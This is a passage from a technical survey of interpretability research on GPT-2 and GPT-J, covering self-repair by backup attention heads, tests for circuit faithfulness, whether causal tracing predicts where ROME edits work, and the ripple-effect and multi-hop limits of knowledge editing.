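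Other heads had made up for the loss. Head 10.7 switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Among the heads that now favoured "Mary", Wang and colleagues picked eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two respond mainly to "John".

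Researchers now call this self-repair, and copy suppression explains part of it. When the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads work differently. They normally attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so they attend to it more when the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues only partly identified the signal that controls this.

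Ordinary ablation is bad at finding backup heads because removing one from an intact model may change almost nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measured each head's effect twice, once with the name movers present and once without them:

score(u) = effect of removing u without the name movers − effect of removing u with them present

A randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 66.5%. When Gong and colleagues instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the score no longer picked out the backup heads, so it doesn't just reflect a weakened model. A measure closer to the one Wang and colleagues had used reached 97.1%, but it requires knowing which two answers to compare.

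In their version of the experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them together with the eight backup heads lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. Adding up single ablations would therefore badly underestimate how much the model relies on the group.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so could teach the model to cope with missing heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout. They found the same kind of compensation in a language model trained without it, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

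They used factual prompts from CounterFact and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads. After an ablation, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single heads and ordinary text in several model families. They defined self-repair as

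self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original contribution, so the model did better without that head.

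Some self-repair needs no backup component. Removing a head often reduces the norm of the final residual stream, and layer normalisation then scales up what is left. If the scaling rises by 2%, a logit of 15 gains 0.3, enough to offset much of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small sets of MLP neurons, which differ from prompt to prompt.

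Nobody has established why models develop self-repair when components don't go missing in normal use. Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components may even be the ones whose removal does the least damage. Measuring direct effects can't fully replace ablation, because it misses everything a component does through later ones.

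### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted more than one test of their circuit because of the backup heads. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. They defined F(C) as the average logit difference when every head outside C is mean-ablated, and used it to state three criteria.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

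|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, which is 13% of 3.56 and leaves the 87%. The circuit uses each of its heads only at particular positions, making up 1.1% of all head-position pairs, but all the MLP layers ran normally throughout.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits side by side, and either one is enough to produce the answer. Each is perfectly faithful by itself, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when researchers remove the same heads from both. For every subset K of C, this gap should be small:

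|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

C \ K is the circuit C without the heads in K. In the example, removing the known circuit leaves no heads in C, but the model still works.

The circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps. They then built subsets greedily, at each step adding the head from a random sample that widened the gap most. These subsets produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't say what was missing.

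**Minimality** requires every head v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. For each v there should be some set K of other heads for which this difference is large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Removing head 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed the threshold, a change of 1% of the original logit difference, but some barely did. Removing the backup head 9.0 lowered the difference from 0.45 to 0.41. The criterion is also lenient because the researcher can choose which other heads to remove first, picking the set that makes the head look most useful.

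Faithfulness alone is weak evidence that a circuit is a good explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads, leaving out all the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but it failed the completeness test even on random subsets. The full circuit is clearly the better explanation, but it is still incomplete, since both circuits did about equally badly on greedily chosen subsets.

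All three criteria also use averages, so sentences where the circuit does too well can cancel out sentences where it does too badly. The circuit is defined by connections between heads, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that Wang and colleagues tested it by replacing whole heads. In a comment on the companion post, one of the researchers reported that a stricter test, which also limited the connections, preserved only about 50% of the logit difference.

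### Predicting a mistake

If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make errors more likely. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding an unrelated sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two names are introduced and before John gives something away. In a control version, the added sentence mentioned "John" instead.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
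|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject (John) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object (Mary) | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence isn't harmful in itself, so the prediction was right. This is useful evidence because the researchers hadn't used such passages to find the circuit. According to the companion post, one of them came up with the idea in only about an hour. They admit that someone could have found these failures by trial and error without knowing anything about the circuit.

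The result also shows that the three-step algorithm is too simple. A model that followed it exactly would rule out both names and have no name left to output, yet GPT-2 small still ranked the right name higher more than three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in these passages, but they didn't analyse what happens next.

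### What the circuit leaves out

The largest gap in the explanation is the role of the MLP layers. Removing any one of them had little effect, except for the first, whose removal made the model prefer "John". McDougall and colleagues treat the first MLP layer's output as the token's effective embedding, which would explain why removing it has such a large effect. But removing all the later MLP layers together also made the model prefer "John", with a logit difference of −1.1. Those layers must therefore contribute to the task, but Wang and colleagues left their role to future work.

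They also couldn't fully explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The companion post describes this behaviour as distributed, with many components each contributing a little. The researchers suspected that most language model behaviours are like this, which would make tidy circuits, like the name movers' part of this one, uncommon.

It was also unclear whether larger models use the same circuit. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that a few heads again accounted for most of the direct effect on the logits, but some of them didn't attend to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the main steps in that model, with heads that detect the repeated name, heads that inhibit attention to it and heads that copy the other name. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small, the one in GPT-2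 medium lowered the logit of the repeated name specifically. The paper also argues that part of the circuit is a general mechanism for copying one item from a list of options.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) lists induction and S-inhibition heads for the same task in a model from the Pythia family. The main types of head are therefore not unique to GPT-2 small, though all these models are tiny compared with current ones.

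## Whether tracing shows where to edit, 2023 to 2024

Meng and colleagues used averaged causal traces to choose which layers to edit, and their edits worked. In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared traces and edits one fact at a time and found that a fact's trace is almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of them compatible, which together suggest that an edit can succeed in a layer that had little to do with the original fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored that fact.

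### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completed correctly. They used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28), with a separate edit for each layer. They measured success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

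rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95, the rewrite score is (0.95 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.95.

The tracing effect at a layer was measured by restoring the five MLP layers centred on it and recording how much of the lost probability came back, using the token where this recovered the most. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to edit there.

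Edits to a layer were not more successful for facts with larger tracing effects there. At layer 6, ROME's default layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on the facts with the largest tracing effects. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then pooled the edits from all the layers and tested what predicted their success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

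Most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure must come from layer 28, the last layer tested. Edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and more than 96% at every tested layer except the last. Edits fail at layer 28 because ROME writes its new value at the subject's last token, and no attention heads remain after the final layer to carry that value to the end of the prompt. At the other layers nearly every edit worked, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

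But this ceiling can't explain the whole result. With constrained fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variance, so about a quarter remained for tracing to explain. Tracing explained 0.2 points of it. Other measures of ROME's success also varied more within each layer, and tracing predicted them poorly too:

| Measure of success | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
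|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| New answer on paraphrases | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Unchanged answers for similar subjects | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0% | 62.9% |

Even the 2.4 points of variance explained for paraphrases don't show that tracing helps, because a negative correlation also explains variance. The correlation between tracing and the average of the three scores was somewhat negative at most layers.

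The main result also held on zsRE, in GPT-2 XL, with ten-layer windows, and when the researchers used only the tracing effect at the subject's last token. It also held when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of tracing.

### Five versions of the editing problem

Inserting a false answer is quite different from causal tracing, which restores a true answer after noise has removed it. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more versions of the editing problem, some closer to tracing. They tried each version with ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table uses the Space Needle as an example. Its last column gives the largest increase in explained variance that tracing added, across the four methods, beyond what the choice of layer explained.

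| Version | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Normal | Make "Paris" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the model's answer to the noised prompt more likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Seattle" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Seattle" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Noise added to "Space Needle" | Make "Seattle" more likely | 3.2 points |

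Tracing was no better at choosing the layer for Fact Erasure than for writing a new fact. This is perhaps its most surprising failure, because someone deleting a fact would seem to have more need of its location.

Only Fact Forcing with fine-tuning showed a noticeable positive relationship. With ROME, tracing added just 0.3 points. Fact Forcing has the same aim as Fact Amplification and differs only in the noise, so the noise must create the relationship. This makes sense because an edit that works on a noised prompt has to supply the information the noise destroyed, as restoring a clean value does. But answering questions about a scrambled name has no practical use. Even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

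### How two averages can agree

Meng and colleagues had also compared edits at different layers and found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, where the traces peaked. Both findings can be true, because Meng's team averaged the tracing and editing results over many facts before comparing them.

Suppose that tracing peaks at layer 6 for six of ten facts and at layer 18 for the other four, while all ten are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average trace and the average edit score both peak at layer 6, even though tracing points to the wrong layer for four of the facts. It points to the right layer for the other six only because layer 6 is best for every fact. The two averaged curves provide only one comparison, however many facts go into them, and their peaks could coincide for any reason that makes middle layers easier to edit.

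The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit should preserve. Hase and colleagues had GPT-J write short descriptions of each subject before the edit, then measured how much less probable those descriptions became afterwards. Editing later layers generally gave better results on this measure, called essence drift, which is almost the opposite of the trend for the other scores.

### An edit can outweigh the other layers

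Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten other layers add to the residual stream. They summarised the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

ROME's procedure makes this likely. ROME tunes the new value while running the rest of the model, so the value already accounts for whatever the later layers add, including any support for "Seattle". The weight change then works regardless of what the layer produced before, even if that output did not contain "Seattle".

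The success of edits at layer 25 of GPT-J fits this explanation, because only three layers follow it. Hase and colleagues found their hypothesis surprising, given the damage that swapping layers does. If later layers depend on receiving the right information at the right time, it seems odd that an edit could insert a fact at almost any layer. But ROME computes a different vector for each layer it edits, one that suits the layers that follow, so the layers don't have to be interchangeable for the edits to work.

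Overriding explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that tracing doesn't identify. It doesn't explain how the unedited model finds the answer, which the next two studies examined directly.

### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They concluded that recall usually takes three steps, which for "The Space Needle is in downtown" would be:

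1. At the last token of "Needle", early MLP layers add many things the model associates with the building.
2. Information from the rest of the prompt, which shows that the answer should be a place, moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers read from "Needle" and write the requested item, "Seattle", at the last position.

They traced the movement of information with attention knockout, which sets the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity in several neighbouring layers. This makes the attention weights zero and stops any direct transfer between those positions in those layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. So the relation reaches the last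 position before the information about the subject does.

Geva and colleagues found evidence for the first step by reading the residual stream as if it were the final layer's output. They multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 top-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. In the upper layers, nearly half did. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".

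They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that token. Removing early MLP layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while removing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Zero ablation may exaggerate these effects, and the measure counts related words even when they don't reflect facts about the subject. For example, the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand".

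For the third step, the researchers checked whether the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. When they blocked attention to the subject, the figure for attention layers fell to 30.2%.

The heads seem to help select the answer as well as move it. At the subject's position, the answer ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average, so the attention layer had to pick it out from many others. In 30.2% of these cases, the value and output matrices of a single head were enough to link one of the subject's tokens to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers. If these links matter in normal use, the attention weights store part of the fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had supposed that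 late attention only passes on what MLP layers have retrieved.

Spread-out recall helps explain why edits work at so many layers. Many layers contribute to the vector at "Needle", and a change at any of them can affect the answer if it comes before the upper heads read that vector. But this can't be the whole explanation for the missing correlation. If it were, tracing should predict edit success better for facts that depend on only a few layers. Hase and colleagues tested the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, and adding tracing to the choice of layer still explained only 0.2 points more of the variance in success.

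### Several weak contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked more closely at what the components write at the last position. They converted each component's output directly into logits, working mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, they could also split its effect into a part from the subject and a part from the relation.

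For prompts such as "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", they found four kinds of contribution:

| Source | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Subject heads, which read the name | Things associated with Bryant, such as basketball |
| Relation heads, which read "plays the sport of" | Many sports, with no preference for the right one |
| Mixed heads, which read both | Many sports, and basketball in particular |
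| MLP layers at the last position | Many sports, with no preference for the right one |

They called a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject was more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads often promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still made "basketball" more likely.

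The model adds these sources together, so no single one has to determine the answer. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that determines whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "false" is always 1.5, so "true" wins only when both components contribute. For 6, "true" scores 2 and wins, while for 4 or 9 it scores 1 and loses.

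When the researchers patched in the relation heads' outputs from other prompts, performance didn't fall on average, so these heads don't seem to depend on the subject. The evidence is limited, though. The researchers wrote the small dataset by hand and counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Some of the information attributed to the relation may also have come from the subject, because earlier heads had already copied subject information to the words of the relation.

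Additive recall makes it easier to understand how an edit overrides a fact. In the Space Needle prompt, relation heads would already favour cities in general, including Paris. An edit therefore only has to add enough support for Paris to outweigh Seattle, without removing the model's knowledge of Seattle or replacing the whole mechanism. Chughtai and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that ROME may just insert a "loud" fact, which is consistent with this account.

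They also think it explains why models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The mechanism starts from the representation of A and extracts B, but does not work in reverse. ROME's edits work in only one direction for a similar reason.

The same study points out a gap in the work on the Mary and John sentence. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the two names' logits, so they could explain how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not how it determines that the next word should be a name.

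### Looking inside the lookup

In the three-step account, early MLP layers supply associations with the subject, but the account doesn't explain how their neurons do so. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work this out for the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays.

The researchers made good progress at the level of whole components. They reduced the lookup to five MLP layers from a trained language model, which received the combined tokens of an athlete's name and produced a representation of the sport. This small model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of athletes. But they mostly failed at their more ambitious goal of explaining how the neurons in those layers combine to give the answer. They ruled out some simple hypotheses without finding one that worked.

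The task may be part of the difficulty. Knowing that one athlete plays basketball doesn't help much to predict another's sport, so a model that has memorised a list of athletes needn't contain any general rule for researchers to discover. Neurons may still be useful for studying facts despite this failure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, later had more success tracing circuits through individual neurons.

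Locating a fact in a group of layers is much easier than working out how those layers encode it. A researcher who edits one of the layers still doesn't know which weights stored the old answer.

### Pathways that the model doesn't normally use

Another explanation is that an edit can create a new route to the answer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found this problem in a more precise form of activation patching, then showed that it also applies to rank-one edits.

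Ordinary patching replaces a component's whole output. Subspace patching replaces only the part that lies along a chosen direction. If h is the component's value on the current prompt, h′ its value on another prompt, and v a direction of length 1, the patched value is

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

If the patch changes the answer, it's tempting to conclude that the model uses the direction v to represent whatever differs between the two prompts. Makelov and colleagues gave a small network in which this is wrong. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs

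y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output is always x, and it comes entirely from h₃. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it's always zero.

Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the direction halfway between the h₁ and h₂ axes. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, yet the patch didn't change h₃, the only value the network normally uses. It moved information from h₁, which the network ignores, into h₂, which is normally inactive.

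Researchers have many opportunities to make this mistake in any standard MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the layer's output. A direction that combines one of these dimensions with a normally inactive one can look important when it isn't.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the position signal in the Mary and John task, which depends on which name comes first. They used gradient descent to find a direction that would reverse the signal, once among the neurons of MLP layer 8 (counting from zero) and once in the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for MLP layer 8. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model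 came to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole value | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had almost none. Most of the effect went away when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. In the residual stream, removing the part that the name mover heads can't read barely changed the effect. The direction there seems to be a real part of the mechanism, so subspace patching can work if researchers check for the illusion. The check is necessary because the search could still find a direction that strongly affected the model's answer after they replaced the MLP layer's weights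 with random ones.

They found the same pattern for facts. A one-dimensional patch in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP activation did very little.

A rank-one edit resembles such a patch. If the neurons' activations are x, ROME changes the layer's output by

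(b·x) a

Here b detects the subject and a pushes the model towards the new answer. Makelov and colleagues looked for an intervention on the activations that would have nearly the same effect. An ordinary patch was too weak, so they allowed v to have any length and replaced x with x − (v·x)v. This changes the output by −(v·x)Wv, where W is the layer's second matrix. The best choice of v has the form

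v = α W⁺a + u, with Wu = 0

The first part, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, makes the layer write in the direction a. The second part, u, doesn't affect the output by itself, so the researchers were free to choose one that helps recognise the subject.

In a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers, this intervention nearly reproduced ROME's effect. Without u, its rewrite score fell below 0.001, so it detected the subject almost entirely from activity that does not affect the unedited matrix's output.

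This gives a mechanism for the result of Hase and colleagues. The neurons at "Needle" only have to be active in a pattern that distinguishes the building from others. A rank-one edit can then connect that pattern to "Paris", even if the layer played no part in producing "Seattle". Most layers probably meet this condition, because the name is present in the residual stream throughout.

One objection to calling such pathways illusory is that the coordinates of the three-value network could be rotated so that the "illusory" direction carries the signal and h₃ is no longer special. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix values from different components, such as an MLP layer's neurons and the residual stream. The objection is much weaker there because the components are separate in the model's architecture, not just in the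 notation.

The equivalence is also only approximate. It shows that rank-one editing could work equally well in layers that play no part in recall, but it doesn't rule out a role for the middle MLP layers. Evidence for that role has to come from other experiments, such as freezing or removing the layers' outputs.

### The best edit at a random place

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, first presented at a workshop in 2024, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked how much a successful edit can reveal about location. They argued that a fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each place. Otherwise, one place may look better only because the editing method suits it.

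They studied truthfulness rather than a single fact. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. They then added a vector to the outputs of those heads while the model generated its answers.

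The selected heads did much better than 16 sets of randomly chosen heads on a combined score for truthful and informative answers, and the random sets often had no noticeable effect. At first, this made the location seem to matter a great deal. But the method had used the same activations to select the heads and to compute the vectors, so a head on which the classifier did badly would also get a poor vector.

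Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits directly to make true answers more likely than false ones, allowing changes only through the chosen heads. The best edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads in the same way. But the best edits at the random heads were often just as good, so the success at the selected heads is not strong evidence that those heads control truthfulness.

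They repeated the test with single heads. Among 24 heads chosen at random, editing any one of five was enough to match the fully fine-tuned model, and the classifier hadn't done especially well on any of them. If five heads can each control a behaviour, a successful edit to one of them can't show that the behaviour is located there.

It is less clear how far this applies to ROME, because Wang and Veitch edited attention heads to change a broad tendency, whereas ROME edits an MLP layer to change one association. Their edits were also less local than the number of heads suggests. Each edit wrote only through the chosen heads, but its strength could depend on the outputs of all the heads in the same layer. Edits to 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full fine-tuning, so some locations were better than others. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage when the model was tested on the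 probabilities it assigned to fixed answers instead of on answers it wrote.

Still, the general argument seems right. An edit that works at the predicted place supports the prediction only if comparable edits fail elsewhere. Hase and colleagues had made that comparison for ROME in GPT-J and found that the edits worked almost everywhere.

### Locating individual neurons instead

Some editing researchers responded by trying to locate facts more precisely. *Precise Localization of Memories*, a paper submitted to a 2025 conference, argues that tracing leads to edits that depend on the subject but too little on the relation. For example, after an edit changes a model's answer for the next Olympic host city, the model may give the new answer for the previous host city too.

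The paper's method scores each neuron by its direct contribution to the old answer at the last token of the prompt. The score is the neuron's activation times the amount its output weights add to the answer's logit. The method then changes only the output weights of the highest-scoring neurons.

In GPT-J, edits to the neurons chosen this way succeeded 99.8% of the time. Edits to neurons chosen by the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues succeeded 66.6% of the time. The editing method was the same in both cases, so the choice of neurons can matter a lot, at least when an edit is limited to a few of them.

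This doesn't establish that the better neurons store the fact. The effect of changing a neuron's output weights is proportional to its activation, so an edit to a very active neuron can change the next-word prediction more. The scoring rule gives active neurons higher scores, and they would be good places to edit even if the model had retrieved the fact elsewhere.

### What tracing can still show

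Hase and colleagues think causal tracing measures where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, and that the best place to intervene is a separate question. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. On this view, whether an edit succeeds or fails doesn't show whether the trace was correct.

That defence weakens Meng and colleagues' argument, because they had presented ROME partly as a test of their hypothesis about the middle MLP layers. If tracing and editing measure different things, ROME's success adds little to the evidence from tracing. The evidence for the hypothesis then comes mostly from the experiments that cut the path through the MLP layers and from later work, such as Geva and colleagues' removal of early MLP layers.

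Tracing did help in choosing the token to edit. It picked out the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. A researcher might have guessed this without tracing, because that token is the first position where the model has processed the whole name. The evidence for the token also comes from averages, which was a weakness of the original evidence for the layer. Hase and colleagues note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be a stronger test of whether tracing predicts the best token to edit.

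## What an edit changes besides the edited fact, 2023 to 2026

Starting in 2023, researchers tested whether editing is a good way to teach a model new facts, even if it reveals little about where the model stores them. Edited models mostly don't behave as if they had learned the new fact. They usually repeat it when asked directly, but often can't draw conclusions from it. After hundreds of edits, and occasionally after just one, a model can also lose abilities unrelated to the edited facts.

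### Ripple effects

If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France. Efficacy and paraphrase scores don't test this. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build a benchmark of several thousand edits with six kinds of test. In their main example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

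| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Count Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
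| Relation specificity | Still name the same mother for Prince |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on their own prompt, and only test questions built on facts the model already knew. Even with this favourable scoring, the weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but in GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each of relation specificity and the two composition tests.

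The relation specificity score is perhaps the most worrying, because it covers other facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same, and CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't test these. ROME's key identifies only the subject, so it isn't surprising that an edit to Prince's siblings also affects what the model outputs about his mother.

Facts about popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more related facts to update. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model kept the old answer in only 27%, avoided answering in 31%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 42%.

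### Questions that need several facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of facts. One of their questions asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before editing, the chain runs like this:

WALL-E → Andrew Stanton → Pixar → Emeryville

Two edits then make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow, a fact the edits leave alone, so the chain becomes:

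WALL-E → James Watt → University of Glasgow → Beijing

Zhong and colleagues built chains of two to four facts and kept only those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly. The results below are for GPT-J, in percent. In the last column, GPT-J was prompted to write out its reasoning before answering.

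| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Questions answered | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J's accuracy on questions that require a chain of facts fell from 40.5% to 7.4% after ROME's edits. The model was poor at these questions even before editing, when it knew every fact in the chain. That weakness can't explain the fall, because the edited model could still recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains.

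One reason may be that a ROME edit depends on the subject's key. The question about WALL-E never mentions the University of Glasgow, so that key may never occur in the edited layer. Written reasoning puts the name into the text, which would explain why it helped ROME. But this can't be the whole explanation. In another of the paper's examples, the edit changes the British prime minister and the question is who the prime minister is married to, so the model needs the edited fact first. In such cases the edit may make the new name a likely output without producing an internal representation that the model can use to look up the next fact.

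On a second set of questions, based on facts that changed between 2021 and 2023, ROME's edits did even worse. GPT-J recalled all the new facts but answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions, or 11.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. The unedited model had answered 34.3% and 46.8% of the original versions.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

Both groups also tried giving the model the new fact as text instead of changing its weights. Cohen and colleagues started the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. On edits to random subjects, this scored 82.5% on average with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, compared with 48.7% for ROME. With GPT-NeoX, the scores were 81.0% and 58.3%. These gaps are large, though the comparison isn't perfectly matched because each method's score includes only the edits that worked for that method.

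A prompt has room for one new fact but not for thousands, so a practical system has to find the relevant one. Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, keeps all the edits in a searchable list. The model splits the question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. MeLLo retrieves the edit closest to each smaller question, and the model revises its draft if the edit contradicts it.

With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions and MEMIT answered 11.8% when the edits for only one question were in place at a time. With the edits for 3,000 questions in place at once, MeLLo answered 14.2% and MEMIT 5.4%. MeLLo also worked with GPT-3.5, whose weights outsiders can't edit, and answered 85.5% of the questions about real changes with all 1,868 edits in its list.

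In these tests, supplying updated facts as text was clearly a better way to get a model to use them than editing its weights. Text can't replace weight editing in experiments on where models store facts, because it leaves the stored facts unchanged.

### Letting the model answer freely

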